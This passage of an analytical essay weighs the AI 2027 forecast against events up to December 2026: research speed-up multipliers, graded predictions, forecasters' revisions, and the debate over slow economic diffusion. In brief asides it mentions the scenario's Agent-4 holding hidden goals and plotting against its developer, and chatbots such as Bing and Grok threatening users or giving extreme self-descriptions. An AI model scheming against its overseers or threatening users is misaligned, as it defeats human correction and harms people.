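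But a multiplier of 2.4 is far below 25, let alone 2,000. A speed-up can also come from easy gains that soon run out. Suppose coding takes up half of all research time and AI makes it 5.7 times as fast but speeds up nothing else. Research then goes 1.7 times as fast, but even infinitely fast coding could never raise this above 2. To exceed that limit, AI would have to take over or improve the other half of the work. The same measured speed-up could therefore come from research approaching such a limit or from the early stage of an explosion.

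Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, proposed a test that comes closer to telling them apart. They calculated that progress would keep accelerating without extra staff or chips if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Using speed-ups reported by engineers, they estimated a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. This estimate relies on self-reports and came out two months before METR's assessment, so it could be off in either direction. They also found signs that the figure was rising and did not rule out that it would soon pass 15%.

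The takeoff model depends on the multiplier continuing to rise long after AI has replaced the last human researcher. If it stayed at 2.4, the 118 years of human research would take 49 years instead of ten months. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details, and a year without bottlenecks would leave most of the rise to 2,000 untested.

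## How AI 2027's predictions compare with events up to December 2026

By December 2026, twenty months of the AI 2027 scenario had passed. Its superhuman coder was not due for another three months, so nobody could yet check the takeoff. But AI 2027 gives many dated figures for 2025 and 2026, and several people, starting with its authors, have compared them with events.

### The authors' own grading

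*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) estimates how fast events were moving compared with the scenario. It gives each measurable prediction a "pace of progress", which is roughly the time it took to reach a given level in the scenario divided by the time it took in reality. A pace of 1 means progress is on schedule, and 0.5 means it is half as fast.

Investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion when AI 2027 came out in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025, about two and a half months later. OpenAI reached that value in October, after about six months, so its valuation rose at about 0.4 times the scenario's pace (2.5 divided by 6). AI 2027's authors put the figure at 0.44.

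Across all the metrics, AI Futures Project put progress at roughly 65% of the pace AI 2027 predicted. Averaging by category gave between 58% and 66%. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gave 75%, with a median of 84%, but seven of the 15 were about computing power, which AI Futures Project considers less informative than what AI can do. It therefore chose the lower average, with good reason.

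They also used the 65% figure to recalculate the dates of the takeoff. In their grading, the scenario's takeoff lasts all of 2027, from 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's speed, it would run from 32 to 51 months after publication, or from about December 2027 to mid-2029. They then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, and got a takeoff between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

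The average covers very different results:

| Prediction | In the scenario | What happened | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% time horizon | On course for a superhuman coder in March 2027 | Slightly faster | 1.04 |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly above 1 |
| Leading company's value | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 | 0.44 |
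| Score on SWE-bench Verified | From 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Well below 1 |
| Speed-up of AI software research | Already noticeable in April 2025 | At about that level by the end of 2025 | 0.17 |

The time-horizon score falls from 1.04 to 0.66 if the mistaken curve that AI 2027 originally published counts as the prediction.

Second Thoughts, a newsletter that examined whether AI 2027 was coming true, argued that the 17% matters more than the 65%, because the whole forecast depends on AI speeding up its own development. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that the speed-up had grown about as fast as they expected, but from a lower starting point. They wrote the scenario before METR published its first trial, in which AI slowed developers down, and they overestimated how much AI was already helping. By the end of 2025 the speed-up had only reached the level they had assumed for April, so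 it showed almost no progress relative to their original estimate.

This is a fair defence of the rate AI 2027 predicted. But the wrong starting point was also part of the forecast, and both the old and new values are guesses. AI Futures Project says it wishes it had better estimates.

A note added in July 2026 raised the overall pace to about 75%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70% to 90%, depending on the metrics and the method of averaging. Part of the rise may come from leaving out the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which had been among the worst misses, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power. Leaving out old predictions makes sense in an estimate of current speed, but readers then can't treat the increase from 65% to 70–90% as a measured acceleration.

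### Hits and misses

AI 2027's clearest success is its revenue forecast, though it was too low. According to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026. Anthropic was then earning around $65 billion. The scenario's leading company reaches $55 billion at the end of 2026, 21 months after publication. Anthropic passed that figure within about 17 months, at least 1.2 times as fast as the scenario predicted.

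Kokotajlo argues that revenue is a good test because it is directly related to what AI can do in the real world. It is harder to dismiss than a benchmark score. But revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company devotes to customers, so it can grow faster than AI's abilities for a while.

AI hacking ability also arrived earlier than AI 2027 predicted. In the scenario, Agent-2 is only a little worse than the best human hackers in February 2027. About ten months earlier, in April 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws on its own. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in June and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, but said the practical gain in finding them was unclear. Mythos Preview also resembles Agent-2 only partly, because Agent-2 triples the pace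 of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress, and METR's central estimate for Anthropic implied a smaller speed-up even in October.

AI 2027 overstated the leading American company's lead over its rivals. In the scenario, OpenBrain's rivals trail it by three to nine months, whereas AI Futures Project put the real lead at zero to two months in early 2026. One reader doubted that anyone was in the lead, since different companies were ahead in different areas. This error affects the politics of the story more than its speed. Both endings depend on a single committee deciding whether to slow down, and if several companies are about equally advanced, one company's committee can't decide for the others.

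Progress on coding benchmarks was slower than AI 2027 predicted, though assessments differ on how much slower. *Checking in on AI-2027* calls the prediction of 85% on SWE-bench Verified remarkably close and credits Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 82% at the end of September 2025. It gives the earlier Opus 4.1 80%, while Lifland and Kokotajlo give it 74.5%. The higher figures probably come from letting the model make several attempts and keeping the best. By Lifland and Kokotajlo's figures, the best score at the end of 2025 was 81%, so progress was at least six months behind the prediction.

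The section on mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", was less accurate. China's leader begins to merge the country's AI research into one national effort, and a site beside the Tianwan nuclear plant has enough power for the world's largest computing cluster. By August 2026, its authors had seen no sign of such a merger. In November, Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest. By this point in the story, OpenBrain has also secured itself against criminal gangs and disgruntled employees, but the authors don't think that Anthropic or OpenAI had done so.

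### Who does the grading

The authors chose the metrics, weighted them and ruled on the doubtful cases. They publish their calculations in a spreadsheet, and their choice of average shows that they don't always favour themselves. Still, some of their rulings are generous. AI 2027 says that Chinese models are about six months behind in mid-2026. One version of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* puts the real gap at about four months and another at seven, and both call the prediction basically right.

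They called their prediction about public attention to AI their biggest error, because the survey they had chosen showed no increase. They then wondered whether they should have picked a different measure, since AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year before. A commenter objected that they mostly meet people who already care about AI. One of them agreed that, other things being equal, readers should trust the metric over his impressions, but he also suggested dropping the category, because AI doesn't improve faster when the public notices it. That is a good reason to leave public attention out of a speed estimate, but a grader who reconsiders mainly the metrics that went badly will end up with too high a score.

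Qualitative claims leave even more room for interpretation. Lifland told AXRP that vague statements are more likely to be true, but detailed ones are more useful. AI 2027 is unusually detailed, but one reader gave its claim that companies "frequently" update their models a B or B minus because nobody had defined "frequently". AI 2027 also predicted that coding agents would take instructions through the workplace chat programs Slack and Teams. Its authors found no especially large use of either, but judged the prediction correct in spirit because people did use agents more autonomously. They admitted that their description of how companies write rules for a model's behaviour was an easy prediction, since companies were already doing this when the scenario came out.

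AI 2027 also predicted that AI in public use would cause no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users. This prediction was harder to grade. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". A footnote in AI 2027 excludes behaviour that users provoke, but Grok's was partly provoked and partly spontaneous, so *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* lists it only as a potential counterexample. One of its readers pointed out that claims about whether a model is aligned can't be graded until something goes wrong. This is a serious gap, because the scenario's ending depends on Agent-4's hidden goals.

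Outside checks help less than their number suggests. An independent tracker of 53 predictions had these results in April 2026:

| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead of schedule | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind schedule | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

The first three groups make up 27 of the 53 predictions, or 51%. Without the emerging and untestable predictions, the share is 27 of 31, or 87%. The tracker's creator noticed that predictions about security and government were coming true early, while predictions about capability were running late. He checks his verdicts against the authors' own grading where he can, so the two assessments are not fully independent. Todd also relies partly on the authors' 70–90% figure when he calls AI 2027 one of the most accurate forecasts, although his revenue comparison does not depend on it.

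FutureSearch's retrospective is more persuasive because its forecasters had disagreed with AI 2027 from the start. The scenario had seemed far-fetched to them, and they had expected research bottlenecks, commercial incentives and government intervention to delay the superhuman coder. A year later, they found many of the scenario's specific predictions "scarily close" to reality.

All these checks concern the part of the scenario that its authors considered well grounded. One commenter at Second Thoughts described AI 2027 as two stories, one in which AI improves steadily until early 2027 and another in which there is then a huge break. Success with the steady part is weak evidence for the break, because many people who expect no break would have predicted much the same for 2025 and 2026. Second Thoughts made a similar point, that the two views hardly differ in their predictions until AI becomes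 much stronger. Lifland thought there would be evidence before then, but that people would have to look carefully for it.

### Predictions for the end of 2026

AI Futures Project puts the value of the scenario's leading company at $2.5 trillion at the end of 2026, although Lifland told a reader that the scenario shows $3 trillion for December. Anthropic went public in November, and the Associated Press reported that it was valued at roughly $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading. According to Fortune, the shares stood about 45% above their offer price on 4 December, which implies a value of about $2.2 trillion. This is a little below the $2.5 trillion figure and well below $3 trillion.

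In the scenario, AI also makes algorithmic progress 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. METR's assessment of Anthropic, converted to the same measure, implies about 2.4, so this prediction has probably come true at one company. It had the lowest score in February, 17%, but that score meant little because nobody had measured the quantity.

AI 2027's predictions about time horizons look worse than they did in February. To match the scenario, AI would need an 80% horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of December. Todd had forecast about six hours and thought in October that his forecast was on track. Naam's estimate for September, which he derived from general ability scores, was much higher but still only about 27 hours. He also found that the tasks AI could reliably complete inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than the scenario implies.

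Other predictions for 2026 are less useful for judging the timeline. In the scenario, the stock market rises 30% that year and 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington. Investors and protesters respond to many things besides AI's abilities, so neither result would be strong evidence of when AI will automate research. AI 2027 also puts the world's active AI computing equipment at $1 trillion and its peak power use at 38 gigawatts. These figures are more relevant, but the authors have not yet graded them.

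AI 2027's predictions for 2027 can't be graded yet. They include the theft of Agent-2's weights in February, the superhuman coder in March, AI that reasons in strings of numbers instead of English by April, the superhuman researcher in August, and everything that happens after AI takes over research. In February 2026, AI 2027's authors warned that even by the end of that year it would be hard to be highly confident about whether a takeoff would begin in 2027.

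### How the authors' forecasts moved

While they were grading the scenario, the authors kept changing their own forecasts. Their longer record is one of large revisions. AI Futures Project reports that Kokotajlo's median for AGI was around 2070 in 2018 and had fallen to 2027 by the end of 2022, while Lifland's fell from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025. After AI 2027 came out, both moved later for most of a year and then earlier again:

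| Date of forecast | AGI, Kokotajlo | AGI, Lifland | Automated Coder, Kokotajlo | Automated Coder, Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | | |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | | |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | | |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | About 1.5 years earlier | About 1.5 years earlier | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
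| August 2026 | | | November 2027 | January 2030 |

An **Automated Coder** is AI good enough that a company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It is a slightly weaker milestone than the superhuman coder. AGI here means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually every cognitive task.

In December 2025, AI Futures Project replaced its original models with one that put the full automation of coding about three to five years later. The group attributes much of the change to lower estimates of how much AI would speed up research before that point.

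Newspapers reported the revised timeline in January 2026. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", and the Independent, Inc and the Daily Mirror ran similar stories. AI Futures Project complained of several errors. Some reports implied that the authors had been confident about 2027. Several exaggerated the change by comparing the old most likely year, 2027, with a new median. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved by about two and a half years, from 2028 to the end of 2030, and starting from 2027 added another year. Some reports also attributed to Kokotajlo a date on the project's website that was calculated from Lifland's assumptions.

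The corrections were justified, though this kind of mistake is predictable when a project puts a year in its title and its median forecasts in the supporting material. The reports were right that both authors had moved their forecasts to later dates.

Within three months, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reversed direction and moved the expected arrival of the Automated Coder about a year and a half earlier. Newly tested models had continued the fast trend in time horizons, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This last change rests on his opinion of one model, while the new doubling times are based on measurements.

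The August update changed the dates less but the method more. The forecasters had come to distrust time horizons, partly because nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder needs. They added a forecast based on revenue and one based on **coding uplift**, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. Kokotajlo's central guesses were that uplift was then 2, that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would need an uplift of 20. On those guesses, uplift minus 1 must grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings (log₂ 19), or 21 months, and gives May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, close to what Anthropic's staff surveys suggested, it would take 15 months.

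Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. The agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had chosen the inputs. The forecasters admitted that they might have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views, although they had tried not to look at the results while choosing. Kokotajlo and Lifland remained more than two years apart despite working from the same evidence and much the same model, and one of them said this was causing him increasing angst.

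Lifland and colleagues made their largest revision in November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic. All of them forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress, and they gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, whose timelines were the shortest, had put his median for a superhuman AI researcher at the end of 2028, and Lifland had not expected even an Automated Coder until 2030.

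They reached this conclusion partly through several simple extrapolations. Projecting forward the recent improvement in AI's research taste gave a date of July or September 2027 for a superhuman researcher. Doing the same with the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI performs gave late 2027, and with the productivity gains that staff reported, mid-2028. They also reran their full model and kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, which gave a median of February 2027.

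That last result deserves the least weight. Even the most aggressive version of the model gave the observed acceleration less than a 4% chance, so the method discards at least 96% of the simulated futures and relies on the rest. When something so improbable happens, the model may be wrong, and the remaining futures may then match the evidence for the wrong reasons. The authors looked into why the model failed but reached no firm conclusion.

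Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worried that some people now treated superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline when it was only a possibility.

### Honest updating or an elastic forecast

The simplest defence of these reversals is that the evidence changed a lot over these twenty months. Progress seemed slower than the scenario in 2025, so the forecasters moved their dates later, then moved them earlier when progress sped up in 2026. They published their reasons and probability ranges each time, and the ranges were wide enough to contain most of the later revisions. In August, for example, Kokotajlo's 80% range for an Automated Coder ran from January 2027 to April 2030.

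The less charitable reading is that the forecast can be made to fit any result. If progress is slow, the authors stretch the scenario and say it is on track at 65% speed, and if progress is fast, they return to 2027. The measures have also changed, from time horizons to uplift and revenue, and then to one outside assessment of one company. Since August, the authors have explicitly forecast what will happen if progress is as fast as is technically feasible. This makes the forecasts clearer, but if governments or companies slow AI down, nobody will be able to tell whether the dates were right.

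If a forecaster uses all the available evidence, the direction of the next revision should be unpredictable, because anyone who expects to change their mind in a particular direction should do so now. Kokotajlo's AGI median moved later three times in a row, and his forecasts then moved earlier three times in a row. Six revisions are too few to prove anything, but reacting too slowly would produce this pattern. Mowshowitz similarly argued that people who changed their views in response to METR's report should have made much of that change months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing their internal progress.

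The forecasters' revisions look more like honest updating than evasion. People protecting a failed prediction would be unlikely to spend most of a year moving away from it, or to announce how badly their own model had failed. But honest forecasts can still be unstable. Lifland's expectations moved by more than two years in under three months, mainly because of one report with large error bars and heavy redactions, and another report could move them back. The published medians fairly record what the forecasters believed at the time, but they are a poor basis for any plan that depends on the exact year.

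### What would count against the scenario in 2027

A missed date in March 2027 would show that the scenario was too fast, which its authors already accept. To test the rest of it, someone has to fix in advance how far the story can stretch. The end of 2027 is 33 months after publication, so each pace that the authors have used corresponds to a point in the story:

| Pace | Point in the story by the end of 2027 | What should exist by then |
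|---|---|---|
| 65% | Mid-January 2027 | A progress multiplier of about 3 |
| 75% | Late April 2027 | A superhuman coder and a multiplier above 4 |
| 90% | Late September 2027 | A superhuman AI researcher and a multiplier above 25 |

If the multiplier at every leading company is still below 3 at the end of 2027, and nobody has deliberately slowed down, the scenario will have failed even at the slowest of these speeds. This is a lenient test, since Anthropic's multiplier may already be about 2.4. The evidence against the scenario would be stronger if a company's AI wrote all its code and its multiplier still stayed between 2 and 3 for the rest of the year. That would contradict the takeoff's mechanism as well as its date, because in the scenario the multiplier rises from about 4 to 25 in the five months after AI takes over coding.

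The November forecast is easier to prove wrong. If no superhuman AI researcher exists by the end of 2027, all its authors will have been wrong about something they considered likely. One such miss would not discredit someone who gave the event, say, a 60% chance, since events with a 40% chance happen often. But in the August forecasts, Kokotajlo gave slightly more than a 50% chance of an Automated Coder by the end of 2027 and Lifland gave between 10% and 50%, so the outcome will favour one forecast over the other.

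Any of these tests would need better measurements than anyone has published so far. METR's range for Anthropic, 1.3 to 3, is so wide that it covers most of the difference between a takeoff at 65% speed and no takeoff.

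## Whether capable AI changes the economy as fast as the scenario says

Even if a company builds a superintelligence in 2027, the rest of the world still has to put it to use. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that this would take decades in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Their essay came out two weeks after AI 2027 and soon became its best-known rival. They call AI "normal" but still put it in the same class as electricity and the internet.

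They separate three processes. **Invention** produces new methods and abilities, such as large language models. **Innovation** turns these into products, such as a code editor with AI built in. **Diffusion** is the spread of those products into use, which may require new habits, new laws and new ways of organising work. Each can advance well ahead of the next. For example, GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but that is weak evidence of whether it can practise law. METR's time horizons measure invention, so even a perfect forecast of them would not establish when any economic change would happen.

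### Jobs, robots and factories in the story

In AI 2027, AI has begun to take some jobs by late 2026, and companies have nearly stopped hiring new programmers by July 2027. The biggest changes come after superintelligence. In 2028 OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public, people lose their jobs to it, and GDP growth becomes "stratospheric". Kokotajlo told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that companies would cut their prices as their costs fell, and that the whole economy would boom.

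In AI 2027, industry grows through special economic zones, where the American and Chinese governments waive red tape and AI plans production. Agent-5 directs human builders through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of 2028 the zones make a million robots a month, and by late 2029 people realise they are obsolete. The story allows for some delay, since new medicines arrive every week in 2028 but their progress through the American drug regulator is still "excruciatingly slow".

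AI 2027 supports this pace with several comparisons. During the Second World War, countries converted car factories to make planes and tanks. In the scenario, factories are similarly converted to make robots, but faster because superintelligences manage the work. A modern car factory takes under a year to make cars that together weigh about as much as the factory, so a fully robotic economy might reproduce itself in that time. Plants and insects can double in weeks. The human economy takes about twenty years to double, and the scenario speeds up growth by about 1.5 orders of magnitude, or roughly 30 times, which implies a doubling time of about eight months.

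The wartime conversion is the best of these comparisons, because it shows that frightened governments can reorganise industry quickly. But it mainly changed what existing factories made, whereas the scenario also requires total output to double repeatedly. The car factory is a weaker comparison, because cars can't build a car factory. A robot economy would have to reproduce its mines, steelworks, power stations and chip plants as well as its robots, and the slowest of these could hold back the rest. Kokotajlo and colleagues themselves call all of this hard to predict.

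### Why diffusion might take decades

Narayanan and Kapoor begin with safety. They had earlier compiled a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most still relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old. Complex models are harder to trust where mistakes are serious, because testing often fails to reveal their faults. For instance, a sepsis prediction tool from the health software company Epic seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a treatment for sepsis, so it was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made.

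Organisations are also slow to change. Anyone can open a new AI product the day it is released, but people need time to change how they work, and some changes require many organisations to coordinate. Air traffic control still uses technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks are obvious.

The third limit is how quickly AI can learn outside a computer. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, where better software allows more driving and more driving supplies data for better software. But that process took over two decades, because developers had to keep every round safe. Much of the knowledge within a company is unwritten, so AI may have to learn it separately in each workplace. New medicines and economic policies also require experiments on people, which no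 society will let AI multiply freely.

These limits lie outside the AI, so Narayanan and Kapoor think better AI can't remove them. They say their argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast. In a follow-up essay in their AI as Normal Technology newsletter, they add that self-improvement wouldn't lead to superintelligence, for the same reason, but they admit that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement. The trading firm Citadel Securities makes the economic part of this argument in a piece quoted by Offsetting Behaviour's *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026). It argues that AI doesn't speed up its own adoption by speeding up its own development.

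### Factories and the electric motor

The main historical evidence for slow diffusion is a 1990 paper on the dynamo, or electric generator, by the Stanford economic historian Paul David. According to History News Network, light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881, but an observer in 1900 would have found little sign that electricity was making business more efficient. David reported that in 1899, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. It took roughly another two decades for them to supply half.

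In a steam-powered factory, one engine drove every machine through shafts and belts. Builders stacked the floors around the engine, and the belts all ran at the same speed. The first owners to electrify mostly replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept everything else. Others used "group drive", in which one motor powered a cluster of machines. According to an online summary of David's paper, *The Dynamo & the Computer*, group drive left the old belts and engines in place but idle. Owners had more capital for each unit of output, which lowered measured productivity.

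The large savings came with **unit drive**, which gave each machine its own motor. Without heavy shafts overhead, a factory could be a light, single-storey building with its machines arranged in the order of the work. But this usually required a new building, and David explains in a passage quoted in *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* (Faster, Please!) that replacing "still serviceable" plants didn't pay. Industries that were already expanding, such as tobacco and transport equipment, were the first to build the best electric factories.

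Unit drive spread in the 1920s, about forty years after the first generating stations. In that decade, total factor productivity in American manufacturing (output per unit of labour and capital combined) grew about five percentage points a year faster than in the decade before. David calculated that the growth in electric motors could statistically account for about half of the acceleration.

A valuable technology can be available for decades and achieve little until people redesign their work around it. That probably applies to AI, but electricity's forty-year delay may not. Much of that delay came from waiting for buildings to wear out, and companies don't need new buildings to use chatbots. We also can't tell from one case how long such delays usually last. If AI followed electricity's timetable, its lack of visible effect on productivity four years after ChatGPT's release would be unsurprising,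 and we couldn't tell from it how large the eventual effect will be.

### Why AI might spread faster

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that the boldest users set the pace of adoption, so studying the most cautious ones is a mistake. Hospitals still have no good AI tool for predicting sepsis, but one study found that 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without going through their institutions. People can use AI on phones and computers they already own, and they can instruct it in ordinary language, so a lawyer can consult it much as she would a paralegal. According to a 2024 study, the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in one year.

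Narayanan and Kapoor object that such figures count anyone who uses AI at all. A survey by the American Medical Association found that most doctors used AI, but it counted transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day.

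These numbers give a better idea of how deeply AI had entered people's work, though they are now old. Time spent is also an imperfect measure. AI Futures Project points out that Amazon has changed how people shop, even though the average person spends only a few minutes a week on it.

The project has a good answer to the argument about self-driving cars. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, some after 10 or 20 hours at the wheel, so learning to drive doesn't inherently take two decades of practice. Current AI needs far more data than a person to learn the same thing, but future AI may not.

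A sufficiently capable AI could also do much of the work needed to adopt it. In the 1900s, factory owners and engineers had to discover by trial and error how to lay out an electric factory. In AI 2027, Agent-5 designs the factory and tells the workers what to do at each step. AI Futures Project also expects superintelligence to persuade officials to cut red tape. Such help could remove delays caused by a shortage of expertise, but it would help less where the delay comes from pouring concrete, running a clinical trial or waiting for people who don't want to change. The project accepts that AI faces more barriers in industry, especially where companies must build robots and refit factories.

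AI 2027's strongest point is that AI matters first inside AI companies. Their staff are skilled at using AI, they face little regulation, and they can use a new model before anyone else. Anthropic, for example, quickly switched to code written mostly by AI. Writing code is only part of research, but adoption inside these companies seems very fast compared with the decades factories took to install electric motors.

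### What the takeoff needs from the rest of the economy

Astral Codex Ten distinguishes between bottlenecks to AI progress, such as computing power, and bottlenecks to automation, such as regulations and the time it takes to build a factory. Someone who takes both seriously will expect a takeoff lasting decades, because AI must automate chip factories and other industries before it can become much more intelligent. In AI 2027, OpenBrain does not have to wait for this automation because it improves its software on the chips it already has.

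The takeoff argument requires fast adoption only inside one company, OpenBrain. If every hospital, law firm and car factory ignored AI throughout 2027, OpenBrain's research could still go ahead as the scenario describes. *AI as Normal Technology* is mostly about what happens after that research, so it can be right about the economy even if it is wrong about the takeoff.

The takeoff is independent of the wider economy only if it is quick. In the scenario, OpenBrain earns $35 billion in 2026 and spends $40 billion on computing, so it needs investors to cover the difference. It could probably raise enough money for a nine-month takeoff. If the takeoff lasted five years, OpenBrain would need many more paying customers, or investors who still believed that customers would come. Slow adoption of AI could then slow the research.

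The chapters on 2028 and 2029 assume much more. Fast adoption inside OpenBrain has to produce superintelligence, which must then reach workers through devices they already have and take over most of the work of reorganising their companies. Making a million robots a month would also require obtaining the materials and building the factories. These chapters are less well supported than the takeoff, and a reader can reject their dates while accepting everything up to December 2027.

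Slow diffusion would also provide less safety than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. They argue that AI's risks arise mainly when people deploy it, which makes the speed of invention less important. But in AI 2027, Agent-4 plots against OpenBrain while working only inside the company. A company that gives its own model control of its research has deployed that model, even if nobody outside uses it.

### Many users but little extra output

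By late 2026, more than a billion people were using AI, and the leading AI company's revenue was ahead of AI 2027's forecast. But the number of users doesn't show how much of their work they do with AI. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 study in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. The study estimated that this raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. The gain is a quarter of the share of hours, which is consistent with AI making people 25% more productive while they use it.

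Programmers have adopted AI more than most workers. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* reports that by the end of 2024, programmers in the United States were writing about a third of new software functions with AI's help. The study covered more than 30 million contributions from about 160,000 developers. Less experienced programmers used AI most, but the productivity gains went to experienced ones.

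Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the effect of AI from writing code to finished software. They had data on over 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers who hadn't. Tools that complete a line of code raised coding activity by 40%. The cumulative gain was 140% with the addition of interactive agents and 180% with agents that work on their own. The effect shrank at every later stage, according to MIT Sloan and the paper's abstract:

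| Stage | Change with AI |
|---|---|
| Coding activity | Up to 180% more |
| Projects | 50% more |
| Software releases | 30% more |
| Total use of apps, across four app marketplaces | No increase |

Developers chose when to adopt the tools, so some of the increase may come from people who adopted them just as they became busier. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by combining randomised trials at three companies, with 4,867 developers in total. Code completion raised the number of finished tasks by 26%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 46%, which is consistent with the 40% from GitHub, though neither number measures the gain in useful software.

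Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking effect by human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that extra AI is a poor replacement for missing human work. A simple example shows how strict this limit is. Suppose coding (*C*) and the remaining human work (*H*), such as testing and deciding what to build, are equally important, and both start at 1. With an elasticity of 0.25, output is

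*Y* = (½*C*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

Raising *C* by 180%, to 2.8, increases output by only 24%. Even unlimited coding would increase it by just 26% if people did no more of the remaining work. The equal weights are invented, but the result is close to the 30% rise in releases.

### Data centres and GDP

AI's largest measured effect on the economy so far comes from building data centres. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that in the first half of 2025, investment in computing equipment and software was 4% of US GDP but accounted for 92% of GDP growth, as Fortune (2025) reported. Furman noted that without AI, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, so other sectors would have made up some of that growth.

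Imports reduce the figure further. When an American company buys a foreign chip, investment rises by the price of the chip, but so do imports, which are subtracted when GDP is calculated. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) found that the boom in AI investment had increased total demand much more than GDP. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), Furman estimated that building data centres had raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the effect of the stock market boom. Panday and Gruenwald, economists at S&P Global, had put the effect at about 0.5 percentage points in the second quarter of 2025, but they also counted spending on power, software and research.

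None of these estimates measures how widely AI is used, because a new data centre adds to GDP even if nobody uses it. Productivity is a better test. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* reports that output per hour rose by about 2.5% in the year to early 2026, a rate that resembles a technology boom. Total factor productivity, adjusted for how hard companies were working their existing staff and equipment, rose by only 0.07%. Furman also called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

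The Federal Reserve (2026) observes that heavy investment in general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, typically comes before measurable productivity gains. The current figures fit that pattern, but they would look the same if the investment never raised productivity.

### What would change with superintelligence

So far, the economic evidence mostly supports Narayanan and Kapoor. AI's abilities have improved very quickly, but economic output has barely responded. This is also consistent with AI 2027, in which the GDP boom starts only in December 2027, after superintelligence. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement of November 2025, members of both teams agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until "strong AGI". They defined this as AI that can learn, adapt and work on its own at least as well as top humans.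 They also agreed that if anyone developed and deployed it within the next decade, the effects would not be normal.

Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with AI 2027 about how such AI could be developed. They think AI companies can't build it in the lab, because it would have to learn from long use in the real world, and only as fast as that use allows. AI 2027 argues that automated research could produce it inside a company first. Figures for GDP or working hours can't settle this, because they come from an economy where people still do most of the work.

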